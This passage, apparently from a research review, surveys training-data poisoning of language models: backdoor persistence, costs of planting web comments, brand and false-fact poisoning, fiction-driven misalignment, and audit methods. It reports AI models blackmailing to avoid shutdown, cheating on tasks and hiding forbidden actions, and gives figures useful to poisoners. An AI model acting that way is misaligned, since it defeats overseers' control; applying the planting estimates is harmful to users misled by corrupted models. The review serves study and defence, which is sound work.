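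The experiment also used about 500,000 planted documents, or 0.1% of the text, which is far more than 250. Hu and colleagues tried smaller numbers with another trigger, a rare string of characters, in single runs of the largest model. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of requests with about 500,000 documents, but on only 1.4% with 2,500. With about 50,000 it succeeded on 0.8%, which suggests that differences between rates this low are mostly noise. Still, the agents never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so some of the backdoor survived.

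The study is good evidence that backdoors can survive post-training and that larger models can retain them better. It doesn't test whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data matters more, because models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text.

### From a public comment to a training corpus

Anthropic considers getting planted documents into the training corpus the main obstacle for an attacker. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to comment on a web page has a 0.13% chance of getting the comment into the corpus, so planting 250 comments would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Almost 97% of pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post a little over 6,000 comments. The paper's introduction gives the chance as 0.15%, which would lower the number of pages to about 170,000.

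The filters remove most of the comments that reach them. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed basic rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. The filters apply to whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed all three stages only slightly more often than pages with planted ones (7.2% compared with 5.5%). Having GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds to get them past the filters did not significantly improve survival.

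Login requirements could push the number of attempts needed well above 190,000. In the paper's appendix, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If attackers could post only on those pages, and those pages passed the filters at the same rate as the rest, each attempt's chance of success would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts needed would rise to roughly 820,000. However, the paper's sample sizes are inconsistent, since the appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments while the figures in the main text imply only about 6,200. The estimate also relies on one developer's filters, and others may be stricter or looser.

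A bigger problem is that 250 comments are not equivalent to the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would total only about 12,500. The comments were also fluent English, while the documents were largely random tokens, which a filter might catch more often. The figure of 190,000 therefore combines the number of documents from one experiment with the survival rate of a very different kind of text from another.

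Advertisements don't work as a way to plant text in training data, even though they let outsiders put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on about 330,000 archived pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. A script normally fetches the advertisement when a visitor opens the page, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. When the team reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts, about three-quarters of the slots held an embedded frame, whose content stays separate from the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, but it was either Google's automatic topic links or stray code.

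Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that contained planted text. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. When the planted text paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

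A model that rewrites a page is meant to preserve its meaning, so it keeps most claims and drops meaningless characters. Rewriting would probably stop most gibberish backdoors but would leave about two-thirds of planted opinions in the corpus. It might also be less effective against a trigger that looks like normal text, such as a company's name in a file path, but Graf and colleagues didn't test one.

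### A preference for one brand over another

The same team also planted praise for one company in each of three competing pairs, such as Boeing and Airbus, and trained separate models for each pair. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

For each test passage, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to a statement favouring the promoted company with the probability it gave to the same statement with the two company names swapped. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the statement favouring the promoted company was more probable, so 50% means no preference. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score at the lowest and highest of the three rates tested.

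| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before post-training | 0.001% planted, after | 0.1% planted, before post-training | 0.1% planted, after | Share of the shift kept at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

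Planted text at the highest rate shifted every model by about 20 points before post-training. Larger models generally lost more of that shift during post-training, although the largest kept more than the second largest. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size for their backdoor. With only 20 test passages for each pair of companies, a shift of one to three points is hard to distinguish from no shift.

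Part of the drop may come from how the team tested the models. Before post-training, each model answered in the format of the planted text, which in these runs looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant. Afterwards, it answered in the format used for post-training. A preference tied to the first format would appear to shrink even if it were still there.

Planted text without speaker labels, which looks most like a real comment, had almost the same effect before post-training. It added 18.2 points to the largest model's score. After post-training, the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's, so there was no sign of the planted preference.

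Graf and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Many developers follow this with other methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how well these methods remove an existing political preference. They trained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers with different mixtures of Democratic and Republican opinions, then trained each version again on new mixtures.

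A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed the preference from every version. After DPO on a balanced mixture, most of the preference remained, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. This suggests that whether the brand preference disappears depends on the method, and that it may not disappear in every model. But Liu and colleagues planted the preferences during post-training and used further examples on the same questions to remove them, while ordinary chat and safety examples were enough to remove most of the brand preference.

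### Why 250 does not carry over to opinions

If a trigger phrase doesn't appear in the clean text, the model can learn what follows it only from the planted documents. Adding more clean text doesn't change this, which probably explains why the number of documents needed stayed almost constant. Rare songs are easy to exploit in a music recommender for the same reason.

An opinion about Boeing has to compete with everything else in the corpus about Boeing. If there are n real passages on the subject and m planted ones, the planted share is:

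m / (m + n)

If a corpus contains 250 planted passages and 1,000 real ones, the planted passages make up 20% of it. With 20,000 real passages, they make up 1.2%. If their effect on the model depends simply on this share, the number of planted passages has to grow with the corpus.

In the brand experiment, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate of 0.001% required 520,000 planted tokens. That is roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each, which would take about 8 million attempts at a success rate of 0.13%. The planted text produced a shift of 11 points, which shrank to about 2 after post-training. 250 such comments would make up 0.000024% of the training text.

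By coincidence, three of these experiments planted nearly the same amount of text.

| Planted behaviour | Planted tokens | All training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 420,000 | 260 billion | Clear success, but no post-training |
| A harmful command after a trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 500,000 | 100 billion | Success on 1.4% of requests, counting the best of 32 attempts, after post-training |
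| A preference for one company (Graf and colleagues) | 520,000 | 52 billion | A shift of 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 after |

The gibberish backdoor worked best even though its planted text made up the smallest share of the training data. The models, measures and stages of training differ too much to rank the other two, but the comparison shows that the amount of planted text alone is a poor predictor of its effect.

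Whether opinions depend on the planted share is less certain. In the brand experiment, 260,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points before post-training. About 284,000 shifted the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points, even though it had trained on 11 times as much clean text. If only dilution mattered, the second shift should have been much smaller. Another comparison is more consistent with dilution. The 150-million-parameter model moved by 16.0 points with 600,000 planted tokens, while the largest moved by 11.2 points with 520,000 and almost nine times as much clean text. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution.

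The clearest evidence that the share of planted examples matters comes from fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemma 3 model a general liking for Catholicism. Planting 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 had about the same effect as planting 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This contradicts a simple rule that only the number of planted examples counts, and the team notes the contrast with the backdoor study. However, the test covered only a twofold difference in size, and the planted share was 40%, far higher than anyone could expect to reach on the open web.

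Overall damage to a model also depends on the share, but not in a simple way. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a share ε of corrupted text raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Both C and the exponent a changed with model size and training length, so a result from a small model can't simply be scaled up. The study measured general quality and didn't test triggers or opinions.

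For a large model, the number of attempts needed depends heavily on whether it takes a fixed amount of planted text or a fixed share of the corpus. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If 520,000 planted tokens were enough for a corpus of any size, the estimate would stay at 8 million attempts. If the planted text had to make up 0.001% of the corpus, it would take 100 million tokens, or 2 million comments. Planting those would take about 1.5 billion attempts, which is more than two-thirds of the number of pages in a monthly Common Crawl archive. No experiment has yet tested opinions in models of that size.

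### False claims without a trigger

False facts fall between gibberish and brand preferences in how many documents they need, because a corpus may contain little about a particular fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on 500 to 40,000 documents that asserted the same false fact. The models typically began to accept it at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible facts took more. This is many times the amount in the gibberish experiment, even though planted documents compete with far less other text in fine-tuning.

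A smaller amount can still have a measurable effect. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests didn't change. This modest increase occurred without a trigger and at the lowest rate used in the brand experiment.

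False claims also have more influence when a model learns them late in training and they make up a large part of the text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model further on 256,000 tokens, including 100 passages from real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

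The models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text. Most of the questions didn't mention arson. The effect is clear, but the exact rate is uncertain because the three runs trained on the posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers.

Changing the model with 100 Facebook posts took only about 4,500 planted tokens, a hundredth of the amount in the gibberish experiment. But those tokens made up 1.76% of the extra training data, 1,760 times the lowest rate in the brand experiment. The study therefore doesn't show that the same posts would change a model if a crawler collected them with the rest of the web. The 6,400 scripted articles that made Llama more favourable to China's government had a similar advantage, because the model trained on them last.

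A model may also repeat a false claim without relying on it. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. When they compared the true and false capitals directly, the models preferred the false one at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then used the models' answers to seven yes-or-no questions to pick each country's capital from eight cities. This method picked the wrong capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after truthful training. Part of the difference between the two tests arises because the second can correct one wrong answer. Even so, Graf and colleagues also measured brand preference with a direct comparison, so their scores may overstate how often a model would act on that preference.

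## Stories about AI and viral posts as accidental influences on behaviour

Web crawlers also collect text about AI systems, including science fiction about murderous computers, news about chatbots that lied, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. Hardly any of the writers were trying to influence a language model, but they may have done so because a chat assistant is a language model that produces the words of an AI character.

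A pretrained model can predict what a given kind of character will do next. Post-training then teaches it to write the dialogue of one character, an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in its training data scheme against their makers, scheming may be the most probable continuation when the assistant could gain by it. This hypothesis is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people it is supposed to serve.

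If the hypothesis is right, this is a case of meme poisoning, because the stories reached the model through ordinary publication and a fictional computer's crimes are not evidence of how a real assistant should behave.

### Four models with different text about AI

In the first controlled test, *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a keyword list to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, replacing about 9% of the documents. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus millions of machine-written news stories, research papers, film plots and science fiction stories, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision.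 The AI chose badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

The team then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. Articles and podcasts about AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and the added documents covered similar situations. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them.

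| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The bad examples had a small effect on the questions they were written for and none on the others. The 51% score after about 2,800 bad examples per question is weak evidence that the model had learned to expect AIs to misbehave. The team tested both orders of the two options, so a model that ignored their content would score 50%.

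Filtering gives the hypothesis better support, because it lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed favourable and neutral text about AI as well as frightening text, so the result doesn't show which kind was responsible. A single run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the team trained each version only once and can't say how much the scores would vary by chance.

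### Unexpected results after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by direct preference optimization. The model with good examples kept its lead over the model trained on ordinary text. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model.

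The model with bad examples, however, now made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, with or without those instructions. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. The model with good examples made slightly more misaligned choices without the extra instructions, up from 9% to about 13%. The team attributes this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

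In further versions, the team added examples only near the end of training. These examples totalled about 500 million tokens, a tenth of the original amount, but changed the models more than spreading examples throughout training. Bad examples added late could leave a model more misaligned even after post-training. Text added late in training also had an outsized effect in the experiments with Chinese state media and Facebook posts.

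This makes the case against science fiction weaker than the first set of results suggests. Stories on the web are spread throughout pretraining, and when the team spread bad examples the same way, the finished assistant was no worse. But some ordinary text about AI also appears late, since the filter flagged nearly 8% of the documents in the last tenth of training.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

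In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The company's paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and question answering.

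As expected, the copy trained on good documents did best on the two-option questions from the earlier study, and the copy trained on bad documents did worst. All three copies did much better overall than before, and the differences between them were smaller. Those differences shrank further on the textbook questions.

The differences between the copies mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. The good and bad documents had similar effects on five of seven tests of chat answers, including tests of deception and compliance with OpenAI's rules. In the other two, the copy trained on good documents was less likely to blackmail someone who was about to have it replaced, and the copy trained on bad documents showed more concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as well as the untreated copy on every chat test. Tests in which the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks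 it could pass only by cheating, showed no significant difference on average.

The bad documents did not lower these scores, as they should have if simply training on text about misbehaving AIs made a model misbehave. The researchers guess that both sets of documents made alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learned good behaviour more readily in later training.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results.

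| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar to o4-mini, already pretrained |
| Added text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 500 million near the end | 340 million tokens after pretraining |
| Mixed with other text | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Conversations and preferences, including safety examples | Reasoning, mathematics and coding, without safety examples |
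| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tasks |

The amount of added text probably isn't the main reason. Tice and colleagues got a strong effect from 500 million tokens in the last 1% of training, not much more than the 340 million OpenAI used. However, 340 million tokens would be a smaller share of a commercial model's training data. OpenAI's documents also clearly had some effect, because the copies gave different answers to the original questions.

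The choice of tests explains more, because the smaller models couldn't do agentic tasks, so nobody knows whether their good behaviour would have carried over to those tasks either. Reasoning training may also have mattered. OpenAI reports that the effects of the bad documents tended to disappear after this training, and that scores on nearly all the chat tests rose during it, whichever documents the model had started with. Stories about AI therefore seem to affect a finished reasoning model less than the training that follows them.

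### Claude and the blackmail scenario

The best-known claim that fiction influenced a commercial model comes from Anthropic. In 2025 it published tests in which an AI agent reads a fictional company's emails and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short public account of later work on the problem.

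In the full technical report of *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They conclude that the problem was mostly a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted largely of chat conversations and included almost no examples of an agent using tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as its pretraining data suggested. They write that it "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

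One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, when the AI had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently linked good behaviour to the name, so the model relied more on its pretraining without it. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude.

The team also trained models on new fiction in which AIs behaved well. About 14 million tokens of it significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. A larger set, which combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

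This treatment is effective, but its success doesn't identify the cause. Kutasov and colleagues didn't train a Claude model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail people. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from something else. Thrillers about people are an obvious possible source. A character who is about to lose everything and learns of an enemy's affair will often use it, so a model that continued the prompt as a drama might do the same even if its training data contained no stories about evil computers.

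News coverage was less careful than the technical report. In *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, Leistner (2026) reported that Anthropic thought fictional stories online had caused the blackmail attempts. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description is broader than science fiction, since it would include safety research and journalism. Anthropic's statements therefore support the headlines better than its experiments do.

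Anthropic's results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's, but the two companies used different documents and later training. Many of Anthropic's stories narrated a character's reasons and state of mind, and its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's models trained on good documents did better than those trained on bad ones, so the two companies' results agree on the scenario they both tested.

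A separate experiment supports the idea that teaching models the reasons for a behaviour helps them adopt it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed the principles behind their intended behaviour, then on examples of it. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, average misbehaviour in shutdown scenarios fell from 54% to 7% for one Qwen model and from 68% to 5% for another. The team did not test whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's effects faded.

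Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Newer models may have learned about the test from the web, which is one reason these scores are less reassuring than they seem. The models in the stories experiment couldn't have learned about it this way, because Anthropic pretrained them before publishing the scenario.

Good behaviour on one test may not carry over to other situations either. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, Lindsey (2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The update also mentions Claude models that attacked real computer systems and others that tried to cover up forbidden actions. Positive stories might have stopped the blackmail without preventing these behaviours.

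### Further training on popular short posts

Stories about AI could influence a model through their content, while viral posts might influence it through their form, whatever their subject. *Brain rot* is slang for the mental effects of consuming too much trivial online content, and *LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!* reports a test of whether such content affects language models in a similar way.

The researchers took posts from a collection of one million on Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways. The first definition used length and popularity. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined, while comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no more than 500 such reactions. The second definition used content. GPT-4o-mini classified posts as junk or not by checking for clickbait, conspiracy theories and superficial topics, and its classifications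 matched human judgments 76% of the time.

Four existing models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, were then trained on three passes over about 1.2 million tokens of these posts, followed by a short round of ordinary instruction examples. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B under the first definition. Longer, less popular posts made up the rest of each mixture.

| Test, scored from 0 to 100 | Before | 0% junk | 20% junk | 100% junk |
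|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, answered step by step | 77.2 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 57.2 |
| Finding and using information in long texts | 93.9 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 71.0 |
| Risk score for harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 77.6 | 91.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy (lower is better) | 2.2 | 33.5 | 30.0 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism (lower is better) | 33.5 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 73.0 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

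The losses in reasoning and in handling long texts are large and grow with the share of junk. Most wrong answers to the science questions came from skipped reasoning. The model often answered immediately, or began a plan and didn't finish it. Training on very short texts could plausibly cause this, so the paper's term, "cognitive decline", makes the effect sound more mysterious than it needs to.

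The safety and personality results are much less regular. More than half of the rise in the risk score occurred with no junk, so further training on any of these posts weakened the model's safeguards. The score was also higher with 20% junk than with 100%. On the personality questionnaire, the all-junk model scored much higher for psychopathy, but also higher for openness and extraversion. Posts that GPT-4o-mini classed as junk made the model more agreeable than the comparison posts did. A questionnaire only measures which answers a model picks, and a model with damaged reasoning may pick odd ones.

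More training repaired only part of the damage. Even with ten times as many instruction examples, totalling 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the model scored 17 points lower than it originally had on the science questions and 9 points lower on long texts.

According to the paper's abstract, popularity is a better indicator of the effect than length, but this holds for only one of the three tests that measured the two separately. On the science questions, sorting posts by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points, compared with 10 for length alone. On long texts, length mattered more, with a gap of 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity. Length also mattered far more than popularity for harmful requests, where the risk score rose by 28.6 points for short posts and 6.4 for popular ones.

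Even the result on science questions needs checking, because the description of the popularity test labels posts with more than 500 reactions as the control and posts with none as junk. The main experiment used the opposite labels. This is probably a mistake, but if it isn't, unpopular posts caused the harm.

The experiment also exaggerates what viral posts would do to a commercial model, because a late stage of training consisted entirely of such posts. With 20% junk, the model scored only 1.5 points lower on the science questions than the model trained on the comparison posts. Under the second definition, 80% junk did no measurable harm on that test. Unlike the other effects in this report, this one is a loss of competence, and nobody has shown that the posts changed which product or opinion the model favoured.

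### Should people write less about AI risk?

If accounts of dangerous AI make AI more dangerous, their writers, many of them safety researchers, might do better to publish less. The best evidence for this effect is that filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices, including on the held-out questions. The problem could also grow if models come to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, which the web portrays much more negatively than it does chatbots. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites this concern from the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger.

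But voluntary silence would remove much less than the filter, which took out nearly all discussion of AI and still left 31% of choices misaligned. Adding good examples brought the rate down to 9% without removing anything. When Tice and colleagues did both, the result was about the same as adding good examples alone, so removing bad examples seems to help little once a developer has added good ones.

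The good examples also depended on writing about risk. The team generated its test questions from texts such as *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which advanced AI escapes human control, and built the documents around those questions. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option, sees its appeal and rejects it. A model trained on filtered text has few examples of an AI facing such a choice. Examples of an AI refusing to deceive would have been harder to produce if researchers had stopped writing about deceptive AI.

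An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* also describes, provides further evidence for adding context. Models that learned to cheat on tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad in general stopped this wider misbehaviour.

Individual writers have little influence on how models behave, whether they portray AI as kind or murderous. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so the 5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues added during pretraining equal nearly 40,000 novels. Anthropic's first set of stories, at 14 million tokens, was only about as long as 110 novels, but Anthropic, unlike a novelist, could choose when the model trained on them.

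Adding good examples also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points in Tice and colleagues' experiments, although some of that drop may be chance variation between runs. OpenAI's researchers raise the more serious possibility that such documents make a model better at recognising tests of its behaviour without making it behave better. The model would then pick the good answer to a two-option question about deception but still deceive people when nothing suggested a test.

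Filtering is a more natural remedy for ordinary junk posts, because a model can learn little from clickbait that it couldn't learn from better text. Filtering also makes sense for a small part of the writing about AI. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when it is being monitored, and training it on good examples would not remove that knowledge. Developers can leave those pages out of the training data while researchers still publish and discuss them.

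## How to detect that online content has biased a system

In the controlled experiments described so far, researchers chose what the system learned from or read. In the best-known hoaxes, the planted details were too odd to have come from anywhere else. Someone who notices that a chatbot keeps recommending one brand of hiking boots has neither kind of evidence. It makes sense to start with tests anyone can run, and to ask for a company's records only if those tests are inconclusive.

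| Step | What an outsider can do | What needs the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a shift | Put repeated questions to the public product | Find out how often real users ask such questions |
| Turn search off | Compare answers where the product or its API allows it | Check which answers used hidden searches |
| Remove suspect pages | Rebuild the test with saved pages | Run it inside the product itself |
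| Search the training data | Search public archives and the corpora of fully open models | Search a commercial model's corpus |
| Test text completion | Use pretrained models that anyone can download | Use a commercial model's pretrained version |
| Trace an answer to documents | Use fully open models, such as Olmo | Trace any other model's answers |
| Scan for backdoors | Scan models with open weights | Scan most closed models |
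| Look for coordination | Compare public pages, dates and site details | Compare logins and payments on a platform |

### Establishing a shift

An audit of the boots should use neutral questions about the category, such as which boots suit wet trails, without naming the brand. The audits of Russian propaganda produced very different rates largely because their questions differed.

The wording of a question can affect the answer even when the question is neutral. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports that rewording a question changed the recommended brands more than running the same wording again. Commercial tools that track brands with a small, fixed set of prompts therefore produce weekly scores that depend heavily on which prompts they use. An auditor with time for 200 answers will usually learn more by trying 200 wordings once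 each than by running one wording 200 times.

Some repetition is still necessary, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable next word, doesn't fully prevent this. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to rounding in the hardware and to the way providers batch requests. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports that the recommended brands overlapped by only 0.50 to 0.61 when researchers ran the same shopping prompts 30 times within a day. By the overlap measure that FORGE used, two lists of five that share three or four brands score about that much.

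Repeated answers vary less when the outcome being measured is simpler. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues recorded whether each chatbot answer supported a false claim and whether it linked to the Pravda network. Repeated answers differed in whether they supported the false claim 3–4% of the time for three of the four chatbots and 17% of the time for Gemini. They never differed in whether they linked to the network for ChatGPT and Gemini, and differed 3–4% of the time for the other two.

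Repeated runs of one question also contain less information than the same number of separate questions. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent answers is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of runs per question, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question. With 20 questions, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers give about as much information as 36 independent ones. An auditor who treats all 200 as independent will be far too confident.

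To tell whether the rise is specific to the boots, the auditor also needs control brands, similar brands that the suspect pages don't mention. Suppose the boots rise from 3% of answers to 13% over six months, while the controls rise from 3% to 7%. A new model or a change in the search engine may have raised them all, so only the boots' extra 6 points need a separate explanation. Several controls are safer than one because brands compete for places on a short list, and a rival may fall just because the boots rose.

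An auditor comparing results over time needs to ask the same questions at both dates. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) put 250 questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in February and September 2026. Each brand's overall share of recommendations barely changed, with a correlation of 0.996. For individual questions, however, the top brand across the three providers changed about 11% of the time. An auditor who checks one question before and after a campaign could therefore easily mistake an ordinary change for an effect of the campaign.

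The auditor should also test the product that people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, cautions that answers obtained through an API, the interface for programmers, may not represent the consumer version. AI products also differ in how strongly they recommend things, which an audit would miss if it counted every mention equally. Among answers that recommended a product, ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79%, Gemini in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%.

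### What no hits can rule out

An audit may find nothing. If the true rate of a bad answer is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is:

P(no hits) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system gives bad answers 1.5% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 200 trials is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 200 trials without a bad answer are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If a million people each asked one such question, a rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 bad answers.

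In Luo and Chen's control test, none of 275 answers based on unaltered pages named an invented brand. Their slightly more cautious formula puts the upper limit on the true rate at 1.38%. That is low enough for their purpose, because even the most resistant model recommended an invented brand in 13.3% of answers once they had altered the pages.

### Turning search off

Once the shift is clear, the auditor can ask the same questions with web search on and off. Each run should start in a new conversation on an account with no saved memories, since a planted memory would affect both sets of answers. If the boots fall from 13% to 3% without search, the retrieved pages are the likely cause. If they stay at 13%, the preference probably comes from training.

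Comparing answers with and without search does not cleanly separate the effects of training and search. Without search, a model may answer more cautiously or name more famous brands, so the auditor should check whether the controls change too. Training and search can also bias the same answer. A model already biased toward the boots by its training may give more weight to a page that praises them, and the drop without search would then overstate the page's effect on its own. Telling an assistant not to search is also less reliable than using a switch, because an outsider may be unable to confirm that it complied.

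A page's date can sometimes rule it out as an influence on a model's pretraining. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* estimates when a model's pretraining data ends by quizzing the model on daily news events, with eight possible answers to each question, and finding the date after which it does little better than guessing. By this estimate, the data for Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards ends in late December 2025, and the data for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models ends in late February 2026. If that is right, a page that first appeared in March 2026 can't have influenced the pretraining of either. An earlier page could have, but its date alone doesn't show that it did.

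### Removing the suspect page

Turning search off removes every page at once. To test one page, the auditor can save everything the assistant retrieved, give it to the model through an API, and then repeat the question without the suspect page. Deleting the page also moves up every page below it, which can change the answer because models give the top page the most weight. It is better to fill the deleted page's position with the next search result, or with the same page after changing only the brand name, as Luo and Chen did.

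Suppose an auditor does this for 200 different questions about boots. The model recommends the brand in 26 answers with the suspect page and in 6 without it. Matching the two answers to each question gives:

| | Recommended without the page | Not recommended without the page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended with the page | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| Not recommended with the page | 2 | 172 | 174 |
| Total | 6 | 194 | 200 |

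The shift is (26 − 6)/200, or 10 percentage points. The 176 questions with the same result both times reveal nothing about its direction, so the test depends on the other 24. If the page made no difference, these should split about evenly. They split 22 to 2. McNemar's test measures how uneven this is, where b and c are the numbers of answers that changed in each direction:

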